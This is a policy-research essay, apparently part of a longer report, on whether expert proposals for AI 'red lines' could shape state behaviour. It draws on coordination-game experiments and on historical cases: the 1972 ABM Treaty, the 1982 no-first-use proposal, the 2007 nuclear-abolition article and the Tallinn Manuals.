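Good advice also had limits. Under the second scheme, a coin toss over who may defect, the share of rounds in which both players defected fell from 16 to 11 per cent. Average earnings rose from about 5.4 to 5.6 points, a difference that may be due to chance. If mutual defection stands for a war between nuclear powers, 11 per cent is still a high rate.

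*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2007) examined why people disobey advice that would help them by changing who their partner was. In the game, mutual cooperation paid 39 each, mutual defection paid 3 each, and a lone defector got 48 while the other player got 9. Duffy and Feltovich report that players followed the recommendations about 80 per cent of the time. Players resisted some recommendations when they faced other people, but followed them when they faced robots that always obeyed. They also followed them when a human received the robot's earnings, so the resistance did not come from envy or generosity. They had resisted because they doubted that other people would follow the advice. Later experiments have generally found that people follow recommendations that form an equilibrium and disregard those that do not.

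Where one choice always pays more, whether people follow a rule against it may depend on who adopted the rule. McAdams and Nadler describe an experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld in which groups of three decided whether to contribute to a common good. Withholding always paid more, even when those who withheld faced a small deduction. Groups that had voted for the deduction contributed three times as much as groups with no deduction, and three times as much as groups on which the experimenters had imposed it. McAdams and Nadler think that voting for the rule revealed an intention to contribute, which encouraged people who were willing to contribute if others did. By that reasoning, a weak red line could restrain governments that have endorsed it, but not if it appeared only in a think-tank report.

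### When the payoffs point elsewhere

Schelling's heads-or-tails partners did little better than chance once they preferred different outcomes. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, showed that far smaller conflicts of interest can disrupt coordination as much. They asked people to match a partner by choosing either the Sears Tower, Chicago's most famous skyscraper, or the little-known AT&T Building. When a match on either building paid both partners $100, 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower. When the building determined which partner got $101 and which got $100, only about 60 per cent chose it.

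Crawford and colleagues found the same thing with the letters X and Y. When any match paid $5 each, 76 per cent of players chose X, which gives a match 64 per cent of the time. When one partner got an extra ten cents for matching on X and the other for matching on Y, the match rate fell to 38 per cent, worse than tossing coins, because most players chose the letter that favoured their partner. When the larger prize was $6 or $10, most chose the letter that favoured themselves, and they matched a little under half the time. Crawford and colleagues explained this partly by assuming that people think only a step or two ahead. A player who expects the partner to go for the bigger prize will defer, without considering that the partner may do the same.

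This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that states will converge on a line because it is the obvious one. The United States and China would rarely be as close to indifferent between two thresholds as these players were between $5 and $5.10. In McAdams and Nadler's experiment, however, players followed a spinner when $2 or nothing was at stake. The skyscraper game had no recommendation, so players had to guess whether their partner would go by the building's fame or by the money. The spinner indicated a move for each player, which left less to guess. The games differ in other ways, but an explicit recommendation may well withstand conflicting interests better than prominence alone.

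Players can also coordinate on a prominent feature without a recommendation, even when their interests partly conflict. In *Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems* (Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui, 2013), two players separately claimed valuable discs on an on-screen table. If their claims overlapped, neither got anything. Some discs lay nearer to one player's base, which did not affect their value. Players still used nearness to decide who should have which disc, and this helped them coordinate even when it gave one of them more. Nearness suggests ownership, much as a river suggests a border. It is harder to think of a threshold in AI research that both sides would interpret the same way.

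### Whether everyone knows that everyone heard

A red line has to be at least approximately common knowledge, and experimenters have tried to find out how close the approximation must be. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, used a game in which a group's earnings depend on the member who makes the least effort. Each group of players left advice for the next. The advice led to high effort when everyone received it and the experimenter also read it aloud, so that everyone knew the others had heard it. Giving everyone the same advice without reading it aloud was not enough.

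Other experiments suggest that a recommendation can work without being common knowledge. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* describes a stag hunt in which the recommendation worked whether it was common knowledge or only "almost common knowledge". McAdams and Nadler also cite an experiment by Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher in which two players preferred different outcomes. Each received private advice from a predecessor, who earned more if the successor did well. The advice strongly influenced the players, although neither knew what the other had read.

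Differences between the games probably explain some of the disagreement. In the effort game, one doubter can ruin the result for the whole group, so everyone needs to be confident about everyone else. Two players deciding who gives way need less confidence in each other. An AI red line that binds two governments is closer to the two-player case, but one that every state with a large data centre must respect is closer to the effort game. An open letter or a paper on a website resembles advice that every player receives but nobody reads aloud.

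### From students to states

The subjects in these experiments were students and volunteers, not diplomats, military officers or ministers. They earned small sums, on average about $17 for McAdams and Nadler's players and about $15 for Duffy and Feltovich's.

Higher stakes could make people more or less likely to comply, depending on what they are told to do. Suppose that in McAdams and Nadler's game each player lost $10 rather than $1 when both insisted. A player should then give way if the chance of the opponent insisting exceeds 1 in 11, about 9 per cent, so a player told to give way should need little persuading. But a player told to insist should do so only if the opponent is at least 91 per cent likely to give way. Even at the original stakes, players were about 14 percentage points less likely to make the recommended choice when it was to insist than when it was to give way. Deterrence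 requires one state to hold back and its rival to threaten sabotage, and an author will therefore find it easier to persuade the first state than the second.

States also deal with one another for decades, while most of these experimenters deliberately kept changing each player's opponent. Continuity may make a suggestion more effective. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (2011) reports that a recommendation to aim for the best outcome resolved coordination failures in groups with fixed membership. Duffy and Feltovich found that players were more likely to follow advice if it had served them well before, although past success explained only a little of their behaviour. A red line that both sides respected for a few years might gain strength in this way. But rivals who expect to meet again also have a reason to insist now so that they look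 tough later. McAdams and Nadler, in their paper on the spinner, mention that this is a feature of some disputes that the simple game leaves out.

These players also did not have to choose between advisers. In the blackboard sessions two leaders served in turn, so the players never saw conflicting messages, and the cat story contained no competing focal point by design. Governments thinking about AI have many advisers, who propose different lines. If three-quarters of players followed one adviser and a quarter followed another who recommended the opposite, two players would follow the same adviser only 62.5 per cent of the time, and with an even split, only half the time.

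Several parts of a government may be able to block a decision. Suppose the foreign ministry, the armed forces and the intelligence service must all agree to a suggestion, and each accepts it 76 per cent of the time, the rate at which students accepted the quiz winner's suggestion. If they decide independently, all three accept 44 per cent of the time. Two such governments would both accept only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for two individual students. Real ministries consult one another, which could raise or lower these figures, and a determined head of government can overrule all three.

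Lastly, the players had little reason to suspect their advisers. A spinner has no stake in the outcome, and Schotter and Sopher's advisers profited only when the people they advised did well. McAdams and Nadler's leaders earned more when more pairs followed their messages, but their instructions were confidential. Someone who writes about deterrence may hold shares in an AI company, hope for a government post or favour one country, and readers abroad will know it. The players did not need to trust the spinner, so a suspicious government could still follow a suggestion if it expected its rival to do so. But it would have to believe that the rival, which may also be suspicious, would not reject the suggestion because of who made it.

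## How did outside experts' ideas reach the 1972 missile-defence treaty?

Historians cannot withhold a suggestion from some players to see what they do without it, as an experimenter can, so they have to trace an idea through the records of a real case. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each gave up defending its whole territory against the other's missiles. Each could keep two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missiles, with at most 100 interceptors in each. In 1974 they reduced this to one area each.

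The treaty put into practice the idea that both superpowers are safer if neither can defend its cities. American strategists and scientists developed this idea, mostly outside government, and then spent years explaining it to Soviet colleagues, who at first saw nothing wrong with defence.

### Why defence might be dangerous

In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, studied where to base American bombers. They concluded that a surprise attack could destroy much of the force on the ground. Deterrence therefore depended on the weapons that would survive an attack, and a large but vulnerable force might tempt an enemy to strike first.

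By 1960 this concern had spread well beyond RAND. Schelling's essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) described a widespread change in thinking about arms control over "the last year or so", much of it due to attention to surprise attack. Two enemies who both fear a surprise attack have a common interest in removing the temptation to launch one.

Missile defences can increase the temptation to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 150. Against an attack by all 1,000, the defence stops 15 per cent, which hardly helps. But if one side strikes first and destroys 800 of the other's missiles, the victim can fire back only 200, and the attacker's defence stops 150 of them, or three-quarters. The defence is therefore much more valuable to a side that strikes first.

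Defences also give each side a reason to build more weapons. To get 200 missiles through after losing 80 per cent of its force, the victim would now need 1,750 missiles instead of 1,000. Or it could keep 1,000 missiles and put two warheads on each, which is likely to be much cheaper. The 200 surviving missiles would then carry 400 warheads, of which 250 would get through.

Many of the people behind these arguments met at a summer study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1960. Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012) lists Schelling, Morton Halperin, the physicist Hans Bethe, the engineer Jerome Wiesner and Henry Rowen, who had co-written the RAND study of bomber bases. Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) grew partly out of that summer. It treated arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive and less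 expensive to prepare for.

Schelling and Halperin tried out their chapters on a Harvard-MIT seminar. According to the Weatherhead Center's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*, the seminar's members included McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow, Carl Kaysen, Abram Chayes and Rowen. Within about a year, all five were working for President Kennedy, Bundy as national security adviser. Wiesner had also become Kennedy's science adviser by then.

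According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*, Kennedy later called a 1960 special issue of the journal *Dædalus* the "Bible" on arms control. That counts only as a mention on the scale of uptake. Hiring the experts mattered more, because they could then draft policy themselves. They had never been complete outsiders, since the Air Force had paid for much of RAND's work. Few people who publish a strategy can expect the White House to hire them as it did these experts.

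### A file in the Soviet foreign ministry

The Pugwash Conferences had brought together scientists from both Cold War blocs since 1957, and smaller Soviet-American meetings grew out of them. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) describes conversations in 1964 in which American scientists argued that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems would not stop a determined enemy and would set off a race between offence and defence. The American scientists proposed a treaty to limit ABM systems.

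Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, later recalled that the Soviet side had not even thought it necessary to analyse the proposal. He said that, with their memories of the Second World War, they could not have defended a ban on defence to the Soviet public or to themselves, according to the minutes of a 1967 meeting in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967). In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a study of whether the conferences affected the treaty, Rani cites two American scientists who thought that private meetings had made Millionshchikov more sympathetic by the end of 1964.

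American officials were making the same case at almost the same time. In January 1964 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, raised ABM limits with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In his memoir, *On Libya Antimissile defense*, the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023) writes that his superior at the foreign ministry told him to collect all such approaches, whether they came through officials or through scientists at Pugwash. In late 1965 or early 1966 Timerbaev drafted a note asking the Politburo to order a review. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, crossed out a three-month deadline and signed the note.

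With that note, the idea reached the third level of uptake, official process, on the Soviet side. The file is good evidence that what scientists heard at Pugwash reached that level. But the ministry had combined the scientists' reports with approaches from the American government, and the reports might have gone no further on their own.

The note caused an uproar. Aleksandr Shchukin, a senior scientist and one of the main advocates of the Soviet ABM system, invited Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him, somewhat sarcastically, how anyone could forbid defence. Even so, in March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to sound out the Americans about limiting defences, as long as any deal also limited offensive weapons. Foster was unenthusiastic about combining the two.

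### Kosygin's objection

In London in February 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, called the American position on missile defence "obscurantism and misanthropy", according to an American official's notes on the British record (State Department, *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs*, 1967). He understood Washington to oppose defences because offensive weapons cost less, which he saw as a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way".

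Yet Kosygin also said he fully understood that defences would lead the other side to build more offensive weapons. He did not want to develop ABM systems, he said, because they were very costly. He understood much of the experts' reasoning but rejected their conclusion that a ban would help, because he expected both sides to spend the savings on offensive weapons.

In June Kosygin met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch McNamara explained to a "bemused" Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021). Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the greater cause of tension, and that he would agree with McNamara if the two sides considered offence and defence together, according to a later State Department summary, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department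 of State*. McNamara answered that he had meant both. Johnson asked repeatedly when and where talks could begin, but Kosygin would not name a date while the war in Vietnam continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

Two months later Dobrynin told the American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson that the Soviet government had debated the question at length. According to Thompson's record, published by the National Security Archive, Dobrynin said that diplomats had trouble arguing with opponents of an agreement, by whom he clearly meant the military, because these opponents could raise technical points that a diplomat could not dispute. Scientists could dispute such points, and this is probably the most believable way the Pugwash meetings might have affected Soviet policy.

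The American government was not following its experts either. According to a record of a White House meeting, *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967* (1967), Johnson heard that ABM systems on both sides would increase the deaths in a nuclear war, and that the United States did not need one against China. Later that year his administration announced a limited system against China anyway. In the statement naming it Sentinel, held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), the Pentagon explained that American deterrence rested on the ability to absorb any surprise attack and then retaliate. The Pentagon had borrowed this account of deterrence from the experts while preparing to build a system that many of them opposed.

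### Three days in Moscow

In late December 1967 seven Americans, led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, met Soviet scientists, including Shchukin, in Moscow. Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, were in the American group, as was Jack Ruina, who had presented the 1964 proposal to the Soviet side. Doty said that the Americans were speaking as individuals, though their views on strategy were close to the administration's.

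The American Academy of Arts and Sciences minutes do not show the Soviet scientists changing their minds. Shchukin rejected the claim that Soviet defences had led the Americans to develop missiles with several warheads. Another Soviet scientist, Anatoly Blagonravov, thought engineers would go on improving offensive missiles whatever happened to defences, although he conceded that defences could affect the number of missiles.

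The Americans made concessions to the Soviets as well as teaching them. In their discussion paper, the Americans accepted that offensive and defensive weapons belonged in the same negotiation, as Moscow had long maintained. On the Soviet side, Shchukin called this new, interesting and hopeful, and Millionshchikov said he was very satisfied with the shift in his American colleagues' views.

The paper listed four possible courses. The Soviet historian Vladimir Khvostov preferred the fourth, which was to limit offensive weapons and allow a limited deployment of defences. The 1972 agreements had roughly this form, because the two governments signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles alongside the ABM Treaty.

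The group had more trouble deciding how much defence to allow. The Americans wanted to keep ABM systems "thin". Millionshchikov objected that every possible system was relatively thin, and Shchukin said that a defence too thin to upset the balance would be a cobweb. Schelling had seen the same problem with limits on the size of nuclear explosions, since no particular size stands out. The treaty avoided this problem by banning nationwide defence and limiting the number of defended areas and interceptors, which both sides could check by satellite.

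Millionshchikov called the discussion purely academic. He said that if he took these questions to a Soviet leader, the leader would examine him like a student, and he did not yet have the answers. Another Soviet participant complained that no government had carried out a single Pugwash proposal.

Two of those present later took part in the official negotiations. Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser in January 1969 and held secret talks with Dobrynin, and Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation.

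### Who made the commitment

On 1 July 1968 the American and Soviet governments announced that they would negotiate limits on offensive weapons and missile defences. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until late 1969.

With the 1972 treaty, the idea of limiting missile defences passed through the upper levels of uptake almost at once. Each government declared the limits as policy, had to fit its building plans to them, and recognised the other's position by signing. They also agreed to discuss limits on any future defences based on new physical principles, in a statement quoted in the Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present*. Scientists had helped to explain why a limit might be worth having, but the governments supplied all of the commitment, because only they could stop construction or be accused of breaking their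 word.

The experts also had an easier task than someone proposing a new threat. Both superpowers already had the missiles to retaliate, and each believed the other might use them. The treaty required them to leave that threat intact. An author who wants a state to threaten sabotage against AI projects has to persuade it to take a risk it could otherwise avoid.

### Influence or coincidence?

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives much of the credit to an American "epistemic community", a network of government-recognised experts who share a theory of a problem. Since nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, leaders had little experience to learn from and relied on the experts' models. In Adler's account, the US government chose these ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union and became part of the treaty. Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed Forces*, examines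 the Soviet side and argues that networks of scientists influenced Moscow's policy.

But Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Kosygin had complained about the cost of defences before Glassboro. That cost might have led Moscow to build less even without a treaty, though, and it does not explain why he resisted limits in 1967, when he already knew the price. A treaty also offered assurance that the Americans would not build a large system.

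The poor performance of missile defences is a more serious rival explanation. Timerbaev writes that his superior knew an effective defence of the whole country was virtually impossible. If the Politburo had come to believe this too, it could give up a nationwide defence without losing anything. American missiles with multiple warheads made an effective defence even less likely. But these missiles do not clearly support either explanation, because American scientists had been telling their Soviet colleagues since 1964 that defences would provoke more offensive weapons. Soviet leaders may have learned this from the missiles.

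Détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers, gave Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, a reason to want some arms agreement, but it explains less well why they chose this one. On the American side, Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the treaty served people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over Moscow. Some supporters could therefore back it without accepting the theory that each side should leave its cities exposed.

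Soviet leaders had so many reasons to accept limits on missile defence that their acceptance of the experts' conclusion is weak evidence of the experts' influence. For example, if the probability that they would accept limits was 0.8 without the experts' advice and 0.9 with it, the chance that the advice made the difference is (0.9 − 0.8)/0.9, or 11 per cent, assuming it never turned anyone against limits. If the probability without the advice was only 0.3, the chance is 67 per cent.

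Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. In one, the leaders' technical advisers had all given up on missile defence, and the leaders would have signed without the scientists' warnings. In the other, some optimism remained, and the warnings were crucial. The invented figures above then give about a 39 per cent chance that the advice was decisive. The true figure may be lower, because American officials would have made the same argument in the negotiations even without Pugwash.

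Showing whether the scientists mattered requires evidence that would be different if they had not. Timing does not help much, because American scientists and officials approached Moscow in the same year. Soviet leaders did tell the Americans that defences could be destabilising, but Rani points out that they might have said so simply to make negotiation easier. A private document in which Soviet officials made this argument to each other would be far more convincing, but Rani found very little evidence of what advice the leaders received.

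The testimony of participants may be accurate, but it has its own weakness, since the witnesses were not disinterested. In an essay in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), Evangelista recalls that Soviet scientists did not at first accept the logic of mutual vulnerability, and that Americans worked hard to persuade them. He singles out as particularly valuable a 1972 report by Millionshchikov, who wrote it to justify continued government support for Pugwash and so had reason to stress its achievements. Von Hippel (2013) relates that in the 1980s a committee of Soviet scientists also credited American physicists with changing the minds of senior Soviet figures, in a letter asking whether the Americans had since changed their own.

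The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who did not attend the meetings, sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum in 1967 arguing that the American proposal for a moratorium on missile defence would benefit both countries, according to the Sakharov Foundation's *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense*. Rani reports, following Evangelista, that some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash turned against missile defence through their own reflection and by reading American arguments. This reduces the credit due to the conferences and may increase that due to the texts, although these readers were unusually independent and had far less access to leaders than Millionshchikov's colleagues did.

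Comparing issues is more promising. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, describes a plan to compare cases with and without outside networks, and cases with and without political openings. The 1972 agreements allow a small comparison of this kind. At the Moscow meeting, Doty and Ruina warned the same audience about both missile defences and multiple warheads, yet the agreements restricted defences and left both sides free to add warheads to their missiles. Multiple warheads worked and were relatively cheap, whereas missile defences were expensive and unreliable. The experts seem to have succeeded where the governments had little to lose by giving up the weapon.

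Even given this comparison, the experts may have mattered. Governments often keep building weapons that perform badly, so Soviet officials who wanted to stop needed an argument that Shchukin and the military could not dismiss. The American scientists probably helped supply one, and may have brought the agreement forward. It is much harder to believe that they could have persuaded Soviet leaders to give up a defence those leaders expected to work.

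Even the treaty's commitment was limited, because either government could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 because he wanted to build defences against smaller nuclear powers, and the United States withdrew in June 2002. Many arms control experts still defended the idea behind the treaty, but they could not hold Washington to it. Their theory also did not predict the immediate result very well. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* observes that enough goodwill remained for the United States and Russia to negotiate another treaty with relative ease in 2002, and that this treaty led to large cuts in their nuclear warheads.

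## Why have other expert proposals been only partly taken up, or not at all?

Cases like the missile-defence treaty make experts look more influential than they were, because historians search archives for the origins of treaties, but few do so for proposals that governments ignored. Three other proposals help to correct this bias. In 1982 four former American officials asked NATO to renounce the first use of nuclear weapons. In 2007 four other veterans of American government called for a world without nuclear weapons. In 2013 and 2017 groups of lawyers published manuals on how international law applies to cyber operations.

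### No first use

In the early 1980s NATO was ready to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet forces broke through its defences in Germany. McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan, Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith challenged this policy in *Nuclear Weapons and the Atlantic Alliance* (*Foreign Affairs*, spring 1982). They wanted the alliance to move towards using nuclear weapons only if an aggressor used them first. Bundy had been national security adviser and McNamara defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson. Kennan had been ambassador to Moscow, and Smith had led the American delegation in the talks that produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

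In "Nuclear Weapons and the Atlantic Alliance" (1982), McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan, Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith argued that nobody had ever given a persuasive reason to expect even a small nuclear strike to stay limited. Much as Schelling had, they argued that the one clear "firebreak" lay between every other kind of fighting and any use of nuclear weapons. They considered a weaker rule, "no-early-first-use", under which NATO might still use a few nuclear weapons to avert a final defeat, but thought that exceptions too easily become rules. No first use required a stronger conventional defence. They thought NATO could afford one, though they admitted that nobody really knew what it would take.

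Bundy and McNamara sent President Reagan an advance copy of their article on 3 April, with a letter stressing that they were urging study, not offering a final judgement. Both documents are in the Reagan Library's White House file *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021). On 6 April, the day before the article became public, Secretary of State Alexander Haig rejected a no-first-use pledge in a speech. In *Address by Secretary of State Haig*, he called Soviet proposals for such a pledge "tantamount to making Europe safe for conventional aggression". He added that its Western advocates seldom also proposed reintroducing the draft or tripling the size of the American armed forces.

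Bundy answered on television the next evening, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *No-Nuke Pledge*. He suspected that Haig had not read the article. Asked what the four would do now, he said that people long out of government had no power to make decisions but could keep urging their convictions as citizens. The refusal counted as mention, the first level of uptake. At a Harvard panel that June, one speaker said there was zero chance that the Reagan administration would adopt the proposal, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Deterrence, the Freeze, the Future*.

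The most awkward objection came from West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons and would have been the first battlefield. Four West Germans replied in the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*, including Georg Leber, a Social Democrat and former defence minister, and Alois Mertes, a Christian Democrat. Mertes and Leber (1983), in *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops*, restated the case to American Catholic bishops, whose draft letter on war and peace leaned towards no first use. They argued that the nuclear risk had prevented war of every kind because Moscow could not calculate it. In their view, a purely conventional war would threaten the existence of neither superpower, so Moscow could work out what it stood to lose. They also doubted that West European voters would pay for the extra conventional forces.

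Even a slight nuclear risk can make a conventional attack not worth launching. Suppose Moscow would gain 10 from a successful attack and lose 5 from a failed one, and puts its chance of success at 60 per cent. The attack is then worth 4 on average. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that it leads to a nuclear war in which Moscow would lose 500, its value falls to about −6. Any nuclear risk above 0.8 per cent makes the attack a losing choice on average. Without that risk, NATO would need enough conventional strength to push the Soviet chance of success below one-third.

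Yet both sides expected some risk of nuclear use to remain after a pledge. Mertes and Leber wrote that a conventional war between nuclear powers could well turn nuclear despite a pledge, and Bundy and his co-authors conceded that nobody could rule out nuclear use while the weapons existed. In the example, a pledge that cut the risk from 2 to 1 per cent would still leave Moscow deterred. So the dispute was partly about how far Moscow would believe NATO's pledge. NATO would need more conventional defence the more Moscow believed it.

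Bundy and his co-authors had foreseen the German worry. They wrote that West Germany must have a central role in any study, and that Americans would have to accept a share of any larger conventional effort or face "corrosive German suspicion". But they could only recommend this, since Congress and the president would have had to supply the soldiers.

At a summit in Bonn that June, NATO (1982) declared that it would never use any of its weapons except in response to attack. Hansard (1983) records a British defence minister later citing this sentence to Parliament as NATO's policy of no first use of any weapons, and NATO (1983) repeated it in December. The wording resembles the article's proposal, but it left NATO free to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. It was also very close to the position of Mertes and Leber, who wanted everyone to renounce the first use of all weapons,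 including tanks. The article may not have prompted the Bonn wording, since West German leaders had made the same argument before. Either way, a government can use wording like a proposal's while keeping the policy the proposal was meant to end.

Within a week of the summit, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, pledged at the United Nations not to use nuclear weapons first. NZPA-Reuter's *Kremlin N-arms pledge* reported that American officials called this an old proposal, and that a spokesman for the US arms control agency said the West might need nuclear weapons as a last resort against overwhelming conventional force. The pledge had much of what a focal point needs, since it was simple and unambiguous and one superpower had just adopted it. But Washington thought it favoured the side with more tanks, so Moscow's support only made it more suspect. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, after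 its own conventional forces had weakened.

Commentators also disagreed about whether a pledge would mean anything. In The New York Review of Books, the historian Theodore Draper was sceptical of the proposal. A correspondent replied there that a pledge would have real effects, since NATO could no longer plan to use tactical nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that it could not otherwise stop. In terms of the uptake scale, the correspondent expected a declared policy to change plans and capabilities. That is plausible for an alliance of democracies that must explain weapons purchases to their parliaments, and it helps explain why NATO was unwilling to make the declaration.

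American doctrine did not change for the rest of the decade. The Cato Institute's *After the INF Treaty*, written after the superpowers agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, described the American readiness to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons as constant since the early 1950s. NATO shifted in July 1990, when its leaders promised in *The London Declaration* (1990) a strategy that would rely less on nuclear weapons. The British defence secretary told Parliament that nuclear weapons would be "truly weapons of last resort" (Hansard, 1990).

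That wording is close to the weaker rule that Bundy and his co-authors had considered and rejected. The main change since 1982 was that communist governments across Eastern Europe had fallen and a massive Soviet attack had become much less likely. Arms Control Wonk (2020) points out that even then the new language needed strong support from the top and the consent of the allies, and that much of what it achieved has since been undone. The Biden administration considered no first use again in its 2022 nuclear review and rejected it.

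### A world without nuclear weapons

By 2007 many American strategists worried that nuclear weapons would spread to more states and eventually to terrorists. In *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, published in the *Wall Street Journal*, Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2007) argued that relying on nuclear weapons for deterrence was becoming more hazardous and less effective. The four were George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former secretaries of state, William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. They asked the United States to make abolition a joint enterprise of the nuclear powers and listed eight steps towards it, but gave no date for abolition and no target number of warheads. In *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world*, the abolitionist Krieger (2007) was amazed less by the proposal than by who was making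 it.

The goal quickly gained high-level political support. In Prague in April 2009, President Obama committed the United States to seek a world without nuclear weapons. He warned that it might not come in his lifetime and said America would keep an effective arsenal as long as such weapons existed. A collection of the four men's articles, Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2011), includes a photograph of them meeting Obama in the Oval Office that May. In September, Obama chaired a session of the UN Security Council that unanimously passed Resolution 1887, which referred to creating the conditions for a world without nuclear weapons.

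In less than three years, the goal had reached the fourth level of uptake, declared policy, and all five permanent members of the Security Council had voted for it. It got that far partly because endorsing it committed governments to little. Nobody can show that a government has broken a promise to seek something at no particular date, under conditions it will judge for itself, so the steps are a better test of uptake than the goal.

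| Step proposed in 2007 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Change alert postures to give more warning time | The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review kept nearly all land-based missiles on alert |
| Cut nuclear forces | The New START treaty of 2010 capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each; Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026 |
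| Eliminate short-range weapons designed for forward deployment | Washington retired a nuclear cruise missile but kept bombs in Europe; Russia kept its short-range weapons |
| Ratify the nuclear test ban | The US Senate, which had rejected the treaty in 1999, did not vote again; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Secure nuclear materials | Leaders held four summits between 2010 and 2016, and several countries gave up their highly enriched uranium |
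| Control enrichment and guarantee reactor fuel | The International Atomic Energy Agency opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 |
| Stop making fissile material for weapons | Pakistan blocked negotiations |

The remaining step, resolving the regional conflicts that lead states to seek nuclear weapons, is too broad to score. Of the other steps, those that made theft harder or reactor fuel more secure fared best, because almost no government benefits when terrorists steal uranium. Steps that affected the American and Russian deterrents stalled or were reversed once relations between the two countries collapsed.

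The 2010 review also moved a little towards the policy that Bundy and his co-authors had wanted in 1982. It described deterring nuclear attack as the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons, but not the sole one, which left first use as an option.

It is uncertain how much of this the article caused. Washington and Moscow would have wanted a successor to their strategic arms treaty anyway, because it was due to expire in December 2009. The fuel bank owed more to money than to the article. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that Nunn co-chaired, had offered $50 million towards it on condition that governments added more. Outsiders had paid for part of the solution themselves, which a private author cannot do when the proposal is a threat of military action. The article's clearest contribution was probably political cover, because two of its authors had served Republican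 presidents, which made abolition look less like a cause of the left.

### The Tallinn Manuals

The Tallinn Manuals had a more modest aim, which was to state the law that already governed cyber operations rather than call for a new policy. They also had more official support than the 1982 and 2007 proposals. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Estonia, sponsored the project, although the experts wrote in a personal capacity. Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, the second manual, gives its main audience as government legal advisers. Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* reports that legal advisers from more than 35 states attended a consultation meeting on the draft in the Netherlands.

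The second manual contains 154 rules, each with a commentary. According to Just Security, the experts had to agree unanimously on every rule, so the rules are broad. The commentaries record many of the disagreements. For example, the experts behind the first manual agreed that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, but they split on whether it was also an "armed attack", which would have entitled Iran to use force in self-defence. A government considering similar sabotage would therefore have found no agreed answer on whether its rival could lawfully respond with force.

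Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, examined whether states behaved as though they accepted the rules. They studied eleven cyber operations that took place after the first manual appeared in 2013, including the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the 2016 theft of emails from the US Democratic Party. They found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and found that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. They thought the growing need to respond to attacks together might later make governments more favourable to the rules.

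The Sony case shows why a victim might prefer uncertainty. The United States blamed North Korea, but Obama called the attack vandalism, not an act of war, and responded with sanctions. If he had invoked a legal rule against North Korea, other states could have cited the same rule against American cyber operations.

The eleven known attacks are an incomplete sample, though. If a government calls off an operation to obey a rule, or a victim keeps an attack secret, researchers have no incident to study. The method therefore cannot count the attacks that the rules may have prevented. Timing also matters. Boer, in *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, quotes a description of the first manual's aim as saying what the law was in June 2012. If the experts got that right, states that ignored the rules in 2016 may have been breaking the law or beginning to change it, and their conduct would not show that the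 experts had described it wrongly.

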